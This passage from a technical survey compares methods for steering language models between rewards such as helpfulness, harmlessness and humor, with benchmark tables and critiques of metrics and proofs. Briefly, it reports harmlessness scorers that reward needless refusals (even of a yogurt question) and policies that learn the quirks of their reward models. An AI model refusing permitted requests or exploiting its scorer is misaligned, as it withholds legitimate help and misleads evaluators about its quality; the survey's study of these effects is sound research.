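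MOC uses MGDA's shortest-average rule to balance the penalty against the weighted reward. It applies the rule to PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each response scored, instead of to full gradients, which saves enough computation to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Taken literally, the rule stops all training at a weighting once the penalty there reaches zero, because the shortest average of any gradient and a zero gradient is zero.

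He and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on eleven weightings spaced 0.1 apart. They report hypervolume and Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of weightings whose results are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Method | Humor and helpfulness: hypervolume, τ | Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume, τ |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2, 1.00 | 10.2, 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7, 0.78 | 9.3, 0.91 |
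| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.8, 1.00 | 9.0, 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.1, 1.00 | 8.9, 0.96 |

MOC has a large lead on humor and a small one on harmlessness, where multi-objective RLHF was at a disadvantage because it had only five weightings. The τ values are weaker evidence of control than they seem, because τ ignores how much the rewards change. A policy whose rewards rose only slightly from one weighting to the next would still get 1.00.

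### Weights between the trained ones

A model that has trained on weights of 0.3 and 0.4 might treat 0.37 as something in between, as whichever trained value is nearer, or as unfamiliar text. Most published experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Gupta and colleagues train on weights in tenths and test on the same eleven weightings. MAESTRO draws its training weights from a continuous distribution, so its test weights are usually close to weights it trained on.

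To test this directly, He and colleagues drew four random sets of weights in hundredths and gave them to the MOC policy, which was trained on weights in tenths. For both pairs of rewards, MOC's results were in the right order in every set (τ = 1.00), while τ for Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. MOC also had the higher hypervolume each time. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume was between 13.3 and 15.6, compared with 9.3 to 10.4 for Rewards-in-Context.

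This rules out a breakdown on unfamiliar numbers, but the policy could still be rounding each weight to the nearest one it was trained on. No weight is more than 0.05 from a trained one, and the published values of τ suggest only about five weightings per set. A policy that rounded 0.37 to 0.4 would usually still put five well-separated weightings in the right order. Training without any weights between 0.3 and 0.7, then testing in that range, would show whether the policy can interpolate across a wider gap.

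Conditioning may also be incomplete at weights that training does cover. Lee and colleagues reason that a policy that ignored its prefix would in effect train on equal weights. With two rewards, each would then count half as much against the KL penalty as it does for an expert trained on that reward alone. Halving β would correct for this, and the fronts improved when they halved it. They consider this consistent with incomplete conditioning, but they also loosened another limit on divergence in the same runs. The evidence would be weak even without that second change, because a lower β lengthens the front of any policy.

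Smooth averages can also hide abrupt changes in individual answers. The hunting answers in the first section came from a MAESTRO policy, which still listed animals when the weights were equal but refused when all the weight was on harmlessness, so it has to switch somewhere in between. If the switch comes at different weights for different questions, the average scores can still change gradually. Following the weights closely can also make answers worse if the scorer is flawed. On Anthropic's data, the harmlessness scorer rewarded refusing to answer even questions about the health benefits of yogurt.

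Control gets harder with three rewards. When He and colleagues tested MOC on eleven combinations of harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, τ fell to 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humor and 0.51 for helpfulness. A τ of 0.51 means that in about a quarter of the pairs, the combination with more weight on helpfulness scored lower on it. Rewards-in-Context did worse, averaging 0.33 against MOC's 0.66. Some of these reversals may be correct, however. If raising humor lowers helpfulness more than raising harmlessness does, the best policy for 50 percent helpfulness and 50 percent humor can be less helpful than the best policy for 40 percent helpfulness, 40 percent harmlessness and 20 percent humor.

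## One model whose parameters change with the preference weights

The preference weights can scale some of the network's parameters instead of appearing in the prompt. The developer then keeps a set of parameters for each reward and mixes the sets for each request, as in rewarded soups. Unlike rewarded soups, most of the methods below also use mixtures to generate the training responses.

### Training the mixture

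Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) give the general form of this approach in *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP). The developer chooses which parameters will depend on the preference weights and keeps one copy of them per reward. All the rewards share the remaining parameters. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw preference weights w at random.
2. Average the copies with w as the mixing coefficients, which gives a single policy.
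3. Generate responses with that policy and score them by the weighted sum of rewards, using the same w, minus a KL penalty.
4. Update the shared parameters and all the copies.

Each copy's gradient is proportional to its mixing coefficient. With w = (0.9, 0.1), the first copy's gradient is nine times the second's, so each copy learns mostly from its own reward but also from blends of rewards.

The variants differ in how much of the network they mix. The largest keeps a copy of every parameter for each reward, a smaller one copies only the attention layers, and the smallest copies only the final layer. Because the final layer produces the logits, the smallest variant amounts to mixing predictions, as in MOD. In summarization experiments with T5 models, the variant that mixes all the parameters gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and responded more to the weights than a version that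 stated them in the prompt. The smaller variants save memory but lose some quality or range.

With two rewards, the mixtures still lie on a straight line in parameter space, as in a soup, but joint training changes where the line runs. In the earlier two-parameter example, the experts were at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their even average fell 0.9 short of the optimum. If training instead picks the endpoints that give the best average result over all weightings, they land at about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18), and the even mixture falls only 0.05 short. Results are worse at the extremes. With all the weight on the first reward, the model scores −0.53 on it, while that reward's own expert scores 0. Drawing extreme weights more often during training would move the endpoints back toward the experts.

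Results from a related method favor mixing parameters over prompting. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to take a risk level α and maximize the average reward of the worst fraction α of its responses. They found that changing parameters controlled risk more reliably than stating the level in the prompt. A small trained network turns α into mixing coefficients, because the effect of α on the objective isn't linear. A similar network could help with preference weights, because it would let mixtures of three or more sets of parameters follow a curve.

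Liu and colleagues also bound the error at levels between the trained ones. If the policy is within ε of the best result at training levels spaced at most h apart, it is within ε + 2Lh everywhere between them, where L limits how fast results can change with the level. A similar bound should hold for preference weights, but it is of little use if the policy can change abruptly.

### Preference weights as singular values

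Keeping a full copy of the parameters for each reward is expensive. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put all the rewards into one low-rank adapter instead. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Panacea uses the preference weights as some of these strengths:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ + s · (w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + wₙaₙbₙᵀ)

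W₀ is the frozen original matrix. The first k terms have learned strengths σ and are the same for every weighting. The last n terms correspond to the n rewards, and s is a scale learned separately for each matrix. Zhong and colleagues always set k = 8, so each extra reward adds only one column and one row per matrix.

The learned scale s was essential. The shared strengths were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled preference weights of up to 1 would swamp them. When Zhong and colleagues fixed s instead of learning it, every value they tried from 1 down to 0.00001 gave a much worse front. The choice of layers mattered less. Adapting only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting all of them, but adapting only the last ten was worse.

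At each step, training draws preference weights, with extra draws at the extremes, and improves a combined objective. The objective can be the usual weighted sum or the Tchebycheff function, which maximizes

minimum over i of wᵢ · (Jᵢ(π) − zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is an ideal score, at least as high as any achievable score on reward i. The function depends only on the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. It can therefore select policy C in the first section's table, which no weighted sum selects. With an ideal of (8, 8) and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, C's largest weighted shortfall is 1.4, while B's and E's are 2.1. In reinforcement learning, however, Zhong and colleagues apply the function to each response and then average the results, which favors responses that are individually balanced. They consider the function less suitable for reinforcement learning because the maximum reward is hard to determine.

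### What Panacea's proof assumes

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front if the network can represent every distribution over responses and the policy can reach the maximum of the combined objective at every weighting. The first assumption makes the earlier convexity argument apply. Under the second, the parameters that maximize the average objective over random weights must be optimal at almost every weighting, because a shortfall over any range of weights would lower the average.

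The paper calls both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the second is almost the same as the conclusion. The proof requires one set of trained parameters to be optimal for every weighting, even though changing the weights can only move each matrix in a few fixed directions. No straight line achieves this in the two-parameter example. The theorem justifies training on a weighted sum if the adapter is flexible enough, but it doesn't show that an adapter of rank 8 + n is flexible enough.

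The proof also assumes that choosing between two policies by coin flip gives exactly the average of their results. This isn't quite true with a KL penalty, but the front keeps its shape because divergence from the reference model is convex, so the blended policy does at least as well as the average.

### What the tests of Panacea found

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups on up to ten objectives. The table gives hypervolumes for Panacea trained on weighted sums. Hypervolumes can be compared only within a row because their scales differ between rows.

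| Objectives and training method | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 1, reinforcement learning) | 517 | 915 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 2, reinforcement learning) | 519 | 840 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 1, DPO) | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 2, DPO) | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| The same two plus conciseness (Llama 2, reinforcement learning) | 13,519 | 17,097 |
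| Three styles of answer (Llama 3, supervised) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten styles of answer (Llama 3, supervised) | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea's advantage over the soup was large with reinforcement learning and small with DPO. On Llama 1 with DPO, Panacea's Tchebycheff version scored 0.317, slightly below the soup. In the first test, Panacea also beat eleven policies trained separately, one for each weighting. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one reward helped with the other.

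These tests put the soups at a disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues averaged each of the adapters' three factors across experts and then multiplied the averages, instead of averaging the products. In an even mixture of two experts, each expert's own correction therefore has a coefficient of 1/8 instead of 1/2, and products that combine factors from different experts make up the remaining three quarters of the total weight. This doesn't affect the endpoints, but it probably makes the intermediate policies worse. The coefficients shrink further with more rewards. In an even mixture of four experts, each is 1/64 instead of 1/4.

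The twelvefold lead on ten styles also partly reflects the number of dimensions, because hypervolume multiplies across them. A 28 percent lead in each of ten dimensions gives a factor of twelve, and a 20 percent lead in each of three gives roughly the factor seen with three styles. These tests measured how well the models predicted example answers in each style, not the quality of the answers they wrote.

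In one published example, equal changes in the preference weights changed the policy's answers by unequal amounts. When asked how cars get stolen, the policy refused with all the weight on harmlessness and described broad categories of theft with a quarter of the weight on helpfulness. With half the weight on helpfulness it named specific methods, and with three quarters it repeated much of that answer's wording.

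When Karouzos and Aletras retrained Panacea on Qwen3.5-9B, changing the preference weights moved average helpfulness by only 0.16 points and harmlessness by 0.12. This is weak evidence against Panacea, because their training barely changed the model. The trained model's hypervolume was 0.691, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model. The scale s started at zero, and at the learning rate in their shared settings, 0.000001, 500 updates could raise it to only about 0.0005. Zhong and colleagues used a rate of 0.002 for reinforcement learning.

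### One adapter per reward

Karouzos and Aletras call their own method LambdaMix. It gives each reward a full low-rank adapter but trains all the adapters in one run. The design comes from PaLoRA, a method for supervised learning on several tasks, and they adapt it to reinforcement learning. For each layer that has adapters, the parameters are

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) · (λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λₙBₙAₙ)

Here r is the rank of each adapter, α is a fixed constant, and BₜAₜ is the adapter for reward t. The paper sets r = 8 and α = 128, so the scaling factor α/r is 16. Every Bₜ starts at zero, so the policy initially matches the original model at every weighting. The method uses the vector of preference weights, λ, as the mixing coefficients.

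Each update works as follows:

1. Choose λ and mix the adapters.
2. Use the mixture to generate eight responses to each of eight prompts.
3. Score every response on every reward.
4. Standardize each reward separately within each group of eight, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Add up the standardized rewards with weights λ, then standardize the sums over all 64 responses.
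6. Update all the adapters so that responses with high results become more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

The last step uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges a response against others to the same prompt.

In a soup, the helpfulness expert is never trained on text that the harmlessness expert helped generate. At λ = (0.5, 0.5), LambdaMix trains both adapters on responses they generated together, with both rewards applied to each. However, after about the first 30 of the 500 updates, about half the updates train one adapter almost alone. The schedule starts at equal weights and cycles through four settings, two of which by then put over 97 percent of the weight on one reward.

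To find out whether the mixture and the objective both need to vary, Karouzos and Aletras fixed one or both at equal weights during training. They then tested every version of Qwen3.5-9B at the same eleven mixtures. Each range in the table is the highest average score on the safety task minus the lowest.

| What varied in training | Safety: hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Math with instructions: hypervolume | Private rewriting: hypervolume |
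|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and objective | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.810 | 0.386 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.662 | 0.324 |
| Objective only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.632 | 0.324 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 | not tested | not tested |

In the math task, answers had to be correct and follow instructions about format or wording. In the rewriting task, comments had to keep their wording but give fewer clues about who wrote them.

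Varying both the mixture and the objective during training clearly matters, but the narrow ranges in the other rows follow almost directly from the design. If only the mixture varies, both adapters train toward the same equal blend of rewards. If only the objective varies, the two adapters always have the same coefficient. Either way, nothing ties one adapter to helpfulness and the other to harmlessness, so changing the mixture after training can't be expected to trade one quality for the other. The ablation confirms that this tie is necessary, but it doesn't measure what training the adapters together adds over training them separately, which requires a comparison with interpolated experts.

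In the last row, where nothing varied, the two adapters still reached a hypervolume of 0.82, higher than any competing method on this task and model, including interpolated experts at 0.74. More than half of LambdaMix's lead over interpolation therefore appeared without training on different trade-offs. This may be because the mixture trains two rank-8 adapters at once, while each expert has only one. Giving the experts rank-16 adapters would test this.

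Higher average scores also don't guarantee that scores on each prompt will rise or fall steadily as the preference weights change. For a question about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix's answer scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights, and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

### Standardizing each reward

Steps 4 and 5 of LambdaMix come from group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), a 2026 method. They are meant to stop a reward with large values from dominating the update.

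Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Write σₜ for the standard deviation of reward t within a group. The weighted sum in step 5 is then

(λ₁/σ₁) · R₁ + … + (λₙ/σₙ) · Rₙ − a constant for the group

The effective weight on a raw reward is λₜ/σₜ, and σₜ varies across prompts and as the policy changes. Karouzos and Aletras note that the update therefore need not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

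Suppose λ = (0.5, 0.5). On one prompt, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness 0.5, so helpfulness gets 20 percent of the effective weight. On another prompt, the standard deviations are reversed, and helpfulness gets 80 percent. If one response is 1 point more helpful and 1 point less harmless than another, the update favors the less helpful response on the first prompt and the more helpful response on the second.

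This can keep the policy off the Pareto front. On the first prompt, the policy will give up as much as 4 points of helpfulness for 1 of harmlessness, and on the second, as much as 4 points of harmlessness for 1 of helpfulness. If both trades are available in small amounts, reversing them raises each reward by 4 points on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on the other. A policy that applied one exchange rate to all prompts would then dominate this one. The guarantee for maximizers of a weighted sum doesn't cover this case, because the weights vary by prompt.

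Standardization can also amplify small differences. If eight responses are almost equally harmless, their tiny differences count as much as large ones elsewhere. The gap between two standardized rewards also depends on the other responses. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap becomes 2.8 if one answer in eight is correct, but 1.9 if half are.

Whether the benefit outweighs these problems depends on the task. On helpfulness and harmlessness, whose scorers have no natural range, standardization raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on all four models, for example from 0.8481 to 0.8735 on Qwen3.5-9B. On the math task, where both rewards already lie between 0 and 1, it raised hypervolume on two models and lowered it on two, with the largest drop on Qwen3-4B, from 0.737 to 0.656. On rewriting, it lowered hypervolume on both models that Karouzos and Aletras tested, although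 on one of them it removed three cases where raising the privacy weight had lowered the privacy score.

### Routing among adapters

One mixing coefficient per reward applies to the whole network in CLP and LambdaMix. The hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), from Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, lets the coefficients vary by layer and by input. It has three levels:

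- **Adapters.** HoE takes models already fine-tuned on single rewards, subtracts the original model, and compresses each difference into a low-rank adapter. It also merges the differences to create adapters for intermediate weightings such as (0.5, 0.5), using techniques that strengthen changes useful to every reward and suppress conflicting ones.
- **Routers.** A router is a small linear function in each layer that reads the layer's input and decides how much of each adapter to use. Each router trains for one weighting while the adapters stay frozen, with an objective of the Tchebycheff type.
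- **Preference routing.** For n rewards, HoE finds the n adapters or routers whose weightings are nearest to the request and blends them so that their weightings average to it.

Routing by layer could recover some of what a single coefficient loses in the two-parameter example. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and two rewards, a router has only 8,194 parameters, about an eighth as many as a rank-8 adapter for a square layer of that size. However, the third level may be unable to match a requested weight when the experts are unevenly spaced. If the experts sit at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the two nearest to a request for 0.4 are 0.5 and 0.7, and no blend of those averages to 0.4. Evenly spaced experts avoid this problem when there are two rewards.

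Li and colleagues report that, even without routers, HoE's fronts dominated those of rewarded soups and MOD in all seven two-reward tests. They also say HoE approaches the theoretical upper bound set by multi-objective RLHF, but the tests of Panacea showed that separately trained policies aren't an upper bound in practice.

Pareto Merging (Chen and Kwok, 2025) also starts from fine-tuned models. It learns a shared merged model and a small low-rank part that depends on the preference weights, so each set of preference weights gives a different merged model while storage stays close to that of one model. This takes a single merging run in addition to training the original models. The main tests used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models trained on conflicting rewards.

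HoE's costs depend on whether the experts already exist. Li and colleagues list the number of models HoE trains as zero, which leaves out both the single-reward models and the routers. Karouzos and Aletras count everything for their version on Qwen3.5-9B, which has two experts, one merged adapter and a router:

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated in training | Stored adapter parameters | Weightings available |
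|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Two merged experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Five separate policies | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

The number of training responses matters more than the storage differences, which are minor next to a model with 9 billion parameters. LambdaMix also takes less computation to serve for a fixed weighting, because a developer can add its mixed adapters to the original parameters once and then run an ordinary model. HoE's routers and adapters have to run for every token because its coefficients depend on the input.

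## How fronts are measured and how the methods compare

Most of the methods described so far did best in the paper that introduced them, so the rankings can't all be right. Researchers also measure fronts in different ways. A good family of policies has to score high, offer meaningfully different options, and give people the trade-off they ask for, and no single number measures all three.

### What each measure captures

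Hypervolume rewards both high scores and variety, and the reference point determines how much weight each gets. The choice of reference point can therefore change which set of policies ranks higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example with two sets of solutions, P and Q, where lower scores are better. P has the larger hypervolume, 44 to 40, when the reference point is (11, 9), but Q does, 49 to 48, when it is (10, 11).

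The units of the rewards matter less, because rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 multiplies every hypervolume by the same constant, as *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) notes, and so preserves the ranking. The reference point must be rescaled too, and *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) advises constructing it the same way for every set in a comparison. Lee and colleagues put it a tenth of the range below the worst score any method got. With this rule, adding one bad method can change every method's hypervolume, so figures from different papers aren't comparable.

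When the reference point is far from the front, variety among the policies adds little to the hypervolume. Karouzos and Aletras place their reference point at −9 on both safety scores and divide the distances from it by 18. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's policy for equal weights scores 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness. That policy alone has a hypervolume of 14.586/18 × 17.487/18 = 0.787, compared with 0.8735 for all eleven LambdaMix policies together.

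Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights lead to which policy. Take policies A, B and E from the first section's table, which score (8, 1), (6, 5) and (1, 8). If each of eleven evenly spaced weightings gets its best policy, the average weighted reward is 6.55. If the assignment is reversed, so that someone who asks for helpfulness gets the policy that refuses, the average falls to 2.99, but the hypervolume doesn't change. Lee and colleagues report the average weighted reward, which they call the inner product.

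They also report the weighted reward at the worst-served weighting and the gap between the best- and worst-served weightings. The gap can be misleading. With the right assignment, the three policies have a worst case of 5.4 and a gap of 2.6. Giving everyone policy B lowers the worst case to 5 but shrinks the gap to 1, even though the weights then have no effect.

Karouzos and Aletras add three measures of control. One is the span, the difference between a reward's highest and lowest average score across the weightings. A wide span can come from bad policies. On the math task with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE's accuracy had a wider span than LambdaMix's (0.77 against 0.48), but the extra range was at the low end, and HoE's hypervolume was lower (0.82 against 0.89).

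A policy counts as undominated if no other policy in its own family dominates it, so a family with more undominated policies is not necessarily better. On the same task with Qwen3.5-9B, one way of merging experts produced eleven policies, none of which dominated another. Only eight of LambdaMix's eleven policies were undominated, but its hypervolume was much higher, at 0.81 against 0.68.

A reversal occurs when raising a reward's weight by one step lowers that reward's score. Eleven weight settings have ten steps between them, so a policy that ignored the weights and varied only by chance would have about five reversals per reward. On Qwen3.5-9B, Panacea had five on each reward. Even the best policy can have reversals, however. If one reward always equals twice the other, moving weight to the smaller one weakens the total reward relative to the KL penalty, so the best policy scores lower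 on both.

None of these measures shows whether the policies are evenly spaced. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that generates several candidate continuations and picks one by combining several scorers. The paper proves that without rescaling, a scorer's influence equals its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. Rescaling doesn't change which trade-offs the weights can reach, but it makes equal steps in the weights cover the front more evenly.

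### MAESTRO's comparison on LLaMA-2

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with MAESTRO and five other methods. MAESTRO trains most on the reward weightings where it performs worst. The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, with all figures except the costs averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Reward at requested weights | Worst-served weighting | Gap |
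|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| Multi-objective RLHF, eleven runs | 101.94 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

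Training time depends mostly on the number of runs. Each multi-objective RLHF run took about 9.3 hours, as did training each expert for a soup, while MAESTRO needs one run. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context also produce a single model, but training it took extra epochs or stages.

MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume was several times the variation between seeds. It scored 8.87 to Bone Soups' 6.98 on humor and helpfulness, but the two tied at about 1.47 on summaries. The two measures also ranked the methods differently on summaries, where Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods but the highest reward at the requested weights.

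The evidence comparing MAESTRO with multi-objective RLHF consists of plots, in which MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds that of the separately trained policies. In theory, training a separate policy for each weighting should do at least as well, so the separate policies were probably not optimal for their weightings.

The Bone Soups result depends on its settings. Lee and colleagues left out the step that moves the mixed model further from the initial one, because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. They gave each expert's main reward 70 percent of the weight in its reward blend. The front collapsed at 60 percent, which they say the original paper recommends.

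### LambdaMix's comparison on four newer models

Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix, which trains one adapter per reward in a single run, with conditioned policies, merged experts, HoE and separately trained specialists. They retrained the reinforcement learning methods in a common setup based on GRPO. The table gives hypervolumes on the safety task.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
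|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |
| HoE | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.440 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Interpolated experts | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| Five GRPO specialists | 0.471 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| Panacea | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| MOC | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Model before training | 0.367 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.697 |

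LambdaMix scored highest on all three Qwen models but below HoE on Olmo. The same was true on the math task, where LambdaMix scored 0.529 on Olmo and HoE scored 0.558. MOC, which ranked first in its own paper, did worse than the untrained model on Olmo and Qwen3-4B. This may be due as much to the retraining as to the method, because the new setup replaced part of MOC's original algorithm.

The Olmo safety figures are not quite consistent. Interpolating between two experts changed helpfulness steadily, by 2.95 points in total. The endpoints should be the experts themselves, and both belong to a set of five specialists, so helpfulness should span at least 2.95 points across that set, but it spans only 0.53. HoE is built from the same two experts, so its win on this task is hard to interpret.

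On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's policy for equal weights beat ten specialists on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The specialists were two sets of five, trained with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. LambdaMix's policy scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the best specialist at equal weights scored 5.040 and 7.747. A policy that had fully learned one reward should normally beat a compromise on that reward, but LambdaMix's policy was more harmless than the specialists trained only for harmlessness and more helpful than those trained only for helpfulness. The specialists had therefore probably not finished learning.

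The starting values of the adapters may be part of the reason. In each adapter, one of the two matrices starts at zero, and LambdaMix fills the other with random numbers between −0.35 and 0.35. The default range in PEFT, the software library used in the study, is about −0.016 to 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The optimizer changes the zero matrix by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size, so larger numbers in the other matrix produce larger changes in the model. If the specialists used the default, each step moved LambdaMix about 20 times as far as it moved them. The paper does give Panacea's starting values, which were about a tenth the size of LambdaMix's.

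This would also explain why LambdaMix beat every other method on this model even with equal weights throughout training. Retraining the baselines with LambdaMix's starting values would test the explanation.

### The disagreement about prompts

MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt and produced the best fronts in its study. In the other study, putting them in the prompt gave little control. On Qwen3.5-9B, it changed helpfulness by only 0.300 and harmlessness by 0.379, while LambdaMix changed them by 1.93 and 1.98.

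The two studies' results differ less when measured by hypervolume. On the safety task, prompting beat interpolated experts on all three Qwen models, just as MAESTRO beat rewarded soups. Prompting was also the strongest baseline on the two larger models. In both studies, interpolation beat Panacea on helpfulness and harmlessness, though Panacea's own paper found the opposite. On the math task, however, prompting lost to interpolation on all four models.

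The methods differed in many ways besides the weighting of rewards:

| | MAESTRO | Prompt conditioning in the LambdaMix study |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the weights | before the request | after the request |
| Objectives | a description of each | only labels, such as "pku_helpfulness" |
| Algorithm | PPO, four passes over each batch | GRPO-style, one pass over each batch |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
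| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Longest response | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Scorers | based on GPT-2 large | Beaver models with 7 billion parameters |

Weak training seems the most likely cause of the narrow span. The learning rate was a tenth of MAESTRO's, and the policy learned from each batch only once. A model that reads weights in a prompt must first learn that they matter, and until it does, every weighting pushes it toward the same average behavior. MO-ODPO, for instance, needed more than one pass through the summary data.

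The choice of training weights is a less likely cause. In the ablation by Lee and colleagues, a fixed distribution of weights gave a front as wide as MAESTRO's on harmlessness and helpfulness, so a prompted policy can produce a real front there without an adversary. The wording of the prompt probably matters somewhat, since removing the descriptions of the objectives narrowed MAESTRO's front at the extremes. It may have mattered more in the rewriting task, where every request included an instruction to aim for a "balanced operating point" even when the weights at the end were far from balanced.

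More capable base models may respond better to weights stated in the prompt. Prompting's harmlessness span rose from 0.15 on Qwen3-4B to 0.38 on Qwen3.5-9B and 1.21 on Qwen3.6-27B, but its helpfulness span showed no such trend.

Neither study tested the other's new method. A decisive comparison would use both methods to train the same models with the same scorers, tune the learning rate for each, and continue until the scores stopped improving. It would also have to record how far each policy moved from the reference model, because a method can gain reward just by moving further.

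### Whether the scores can be trusted

A policy can learn the quirks of the reward model that trains it, and that reward model will then score it too highly in evaluation. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO still had the best front on both data sets. The Rewards-in-Context front collapsed to well inside the fronts of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context is especially dependent on the reward models used in training because it learns to reproduce their scores. Karouzos and Aletras report no such test.

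On Anthropic's data, the new harmlessness scorer penalized the needless refusals that the original one had rewarded. As a result, the half of every method's front that favored harmlessness got worse on both rewards. This didn't happen on BeaverTails, because a model should refuse most of its prompts.

Replacing the reward models with a language model as judge can make the trade-off itself nearly disappear. *Beyond Compromise* used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge Llama-3.1-8B models trained on Anthropic's data. Two of the models had each trained on a single reward. The reward models scored them 1.12 and −1.23 for harmlessness, a gap of well over one standard deviation, while the judge gave them 8.71 and 8.47, a gap of about a tenth of one. The judge and the reward models agreed that the second model was much more helpful. (The paper's labels for the two models seem to be swapped.)

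By the judge's scores, the more helpful model lost almost no harmlessness. The judge may have missed real harms, or the reward model may have penalized acceptable answers. The needless refusals on the same data set make the second explanation plausible. The ranking of methods also depended on the scorer. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge rated the more helpful model above GAPO and Rewards-in-Context, while the reward models rated it below both.

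Some fronts are short because the rewards hardly conflict. The two summary scorers used by Lee and colleagues ranked pairs of responses the same way 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. When they replaced the quality scorer with another that agreed with the remaining scorer about as often, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained policies differed only slightly. They attribute this to the scorers' near independence. But if two scores were independent under the reference model, training on one would raise it and leave the other unchanged, which is still a trade-off. Something else, such as weak training or little room for improvement, probably contributed.

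A correlation between scores can also fail to predict what training does. On UltraFeedback, Tsoi and Dönmez found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between the reference model's scores for helpfulness and for each of three other qualities, yet MODPO never improved both objectives on that dataset. Tsoi and Dönmez report length and repetition alongside the rewards because long, repetitive answers had distorted the results.

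Rewards that a program can check avoid the faults of learned scorers, but a task's setup can still make them conflict. In the grade-school math task, an answer counts as correct only if it appears inside answer tags, while the added instructions may limit the response to 40 words or require it to be a single JSON object. As the weight moved from accuracy to instructions, LambdaMix's accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 95 to 47 percent. Much of the drop probably came from missing tags or too little space to work out the answer, rather than from a loss of math ability.

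The test sets are small, which limits how much small differences in score mean. The rewriting task had only 111 test comments, and the math task had 300 problems. On the rewriting task, prompting changed Qwen3.5-9B's privacy score by 0.009, which corresponds to a single comment. The LambdaMix study doesn't report how much its results vary between seeds. Averages also hide differences between prompts, as with the marketing question in the previous section.

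Both comparisons cover a narrow range of conditions. All but one of their tests use two rewards, and the other uses three rewards with 13 weightings. The largest model has 27 billion parameters.

Neither comparison includes human ratings. In the earlier study of personalized soups, crowdworkers preferred a single model given the preferences in its prompt, while GPT-4 preferred the soups. Automatic scores may therefore not settle the dispute about prompts. Evidence from deployed models would help, but the in-house model built from three merged experts offers only one fixed compromise, so its use in production doesn't show whether people can steer a family of policies well.

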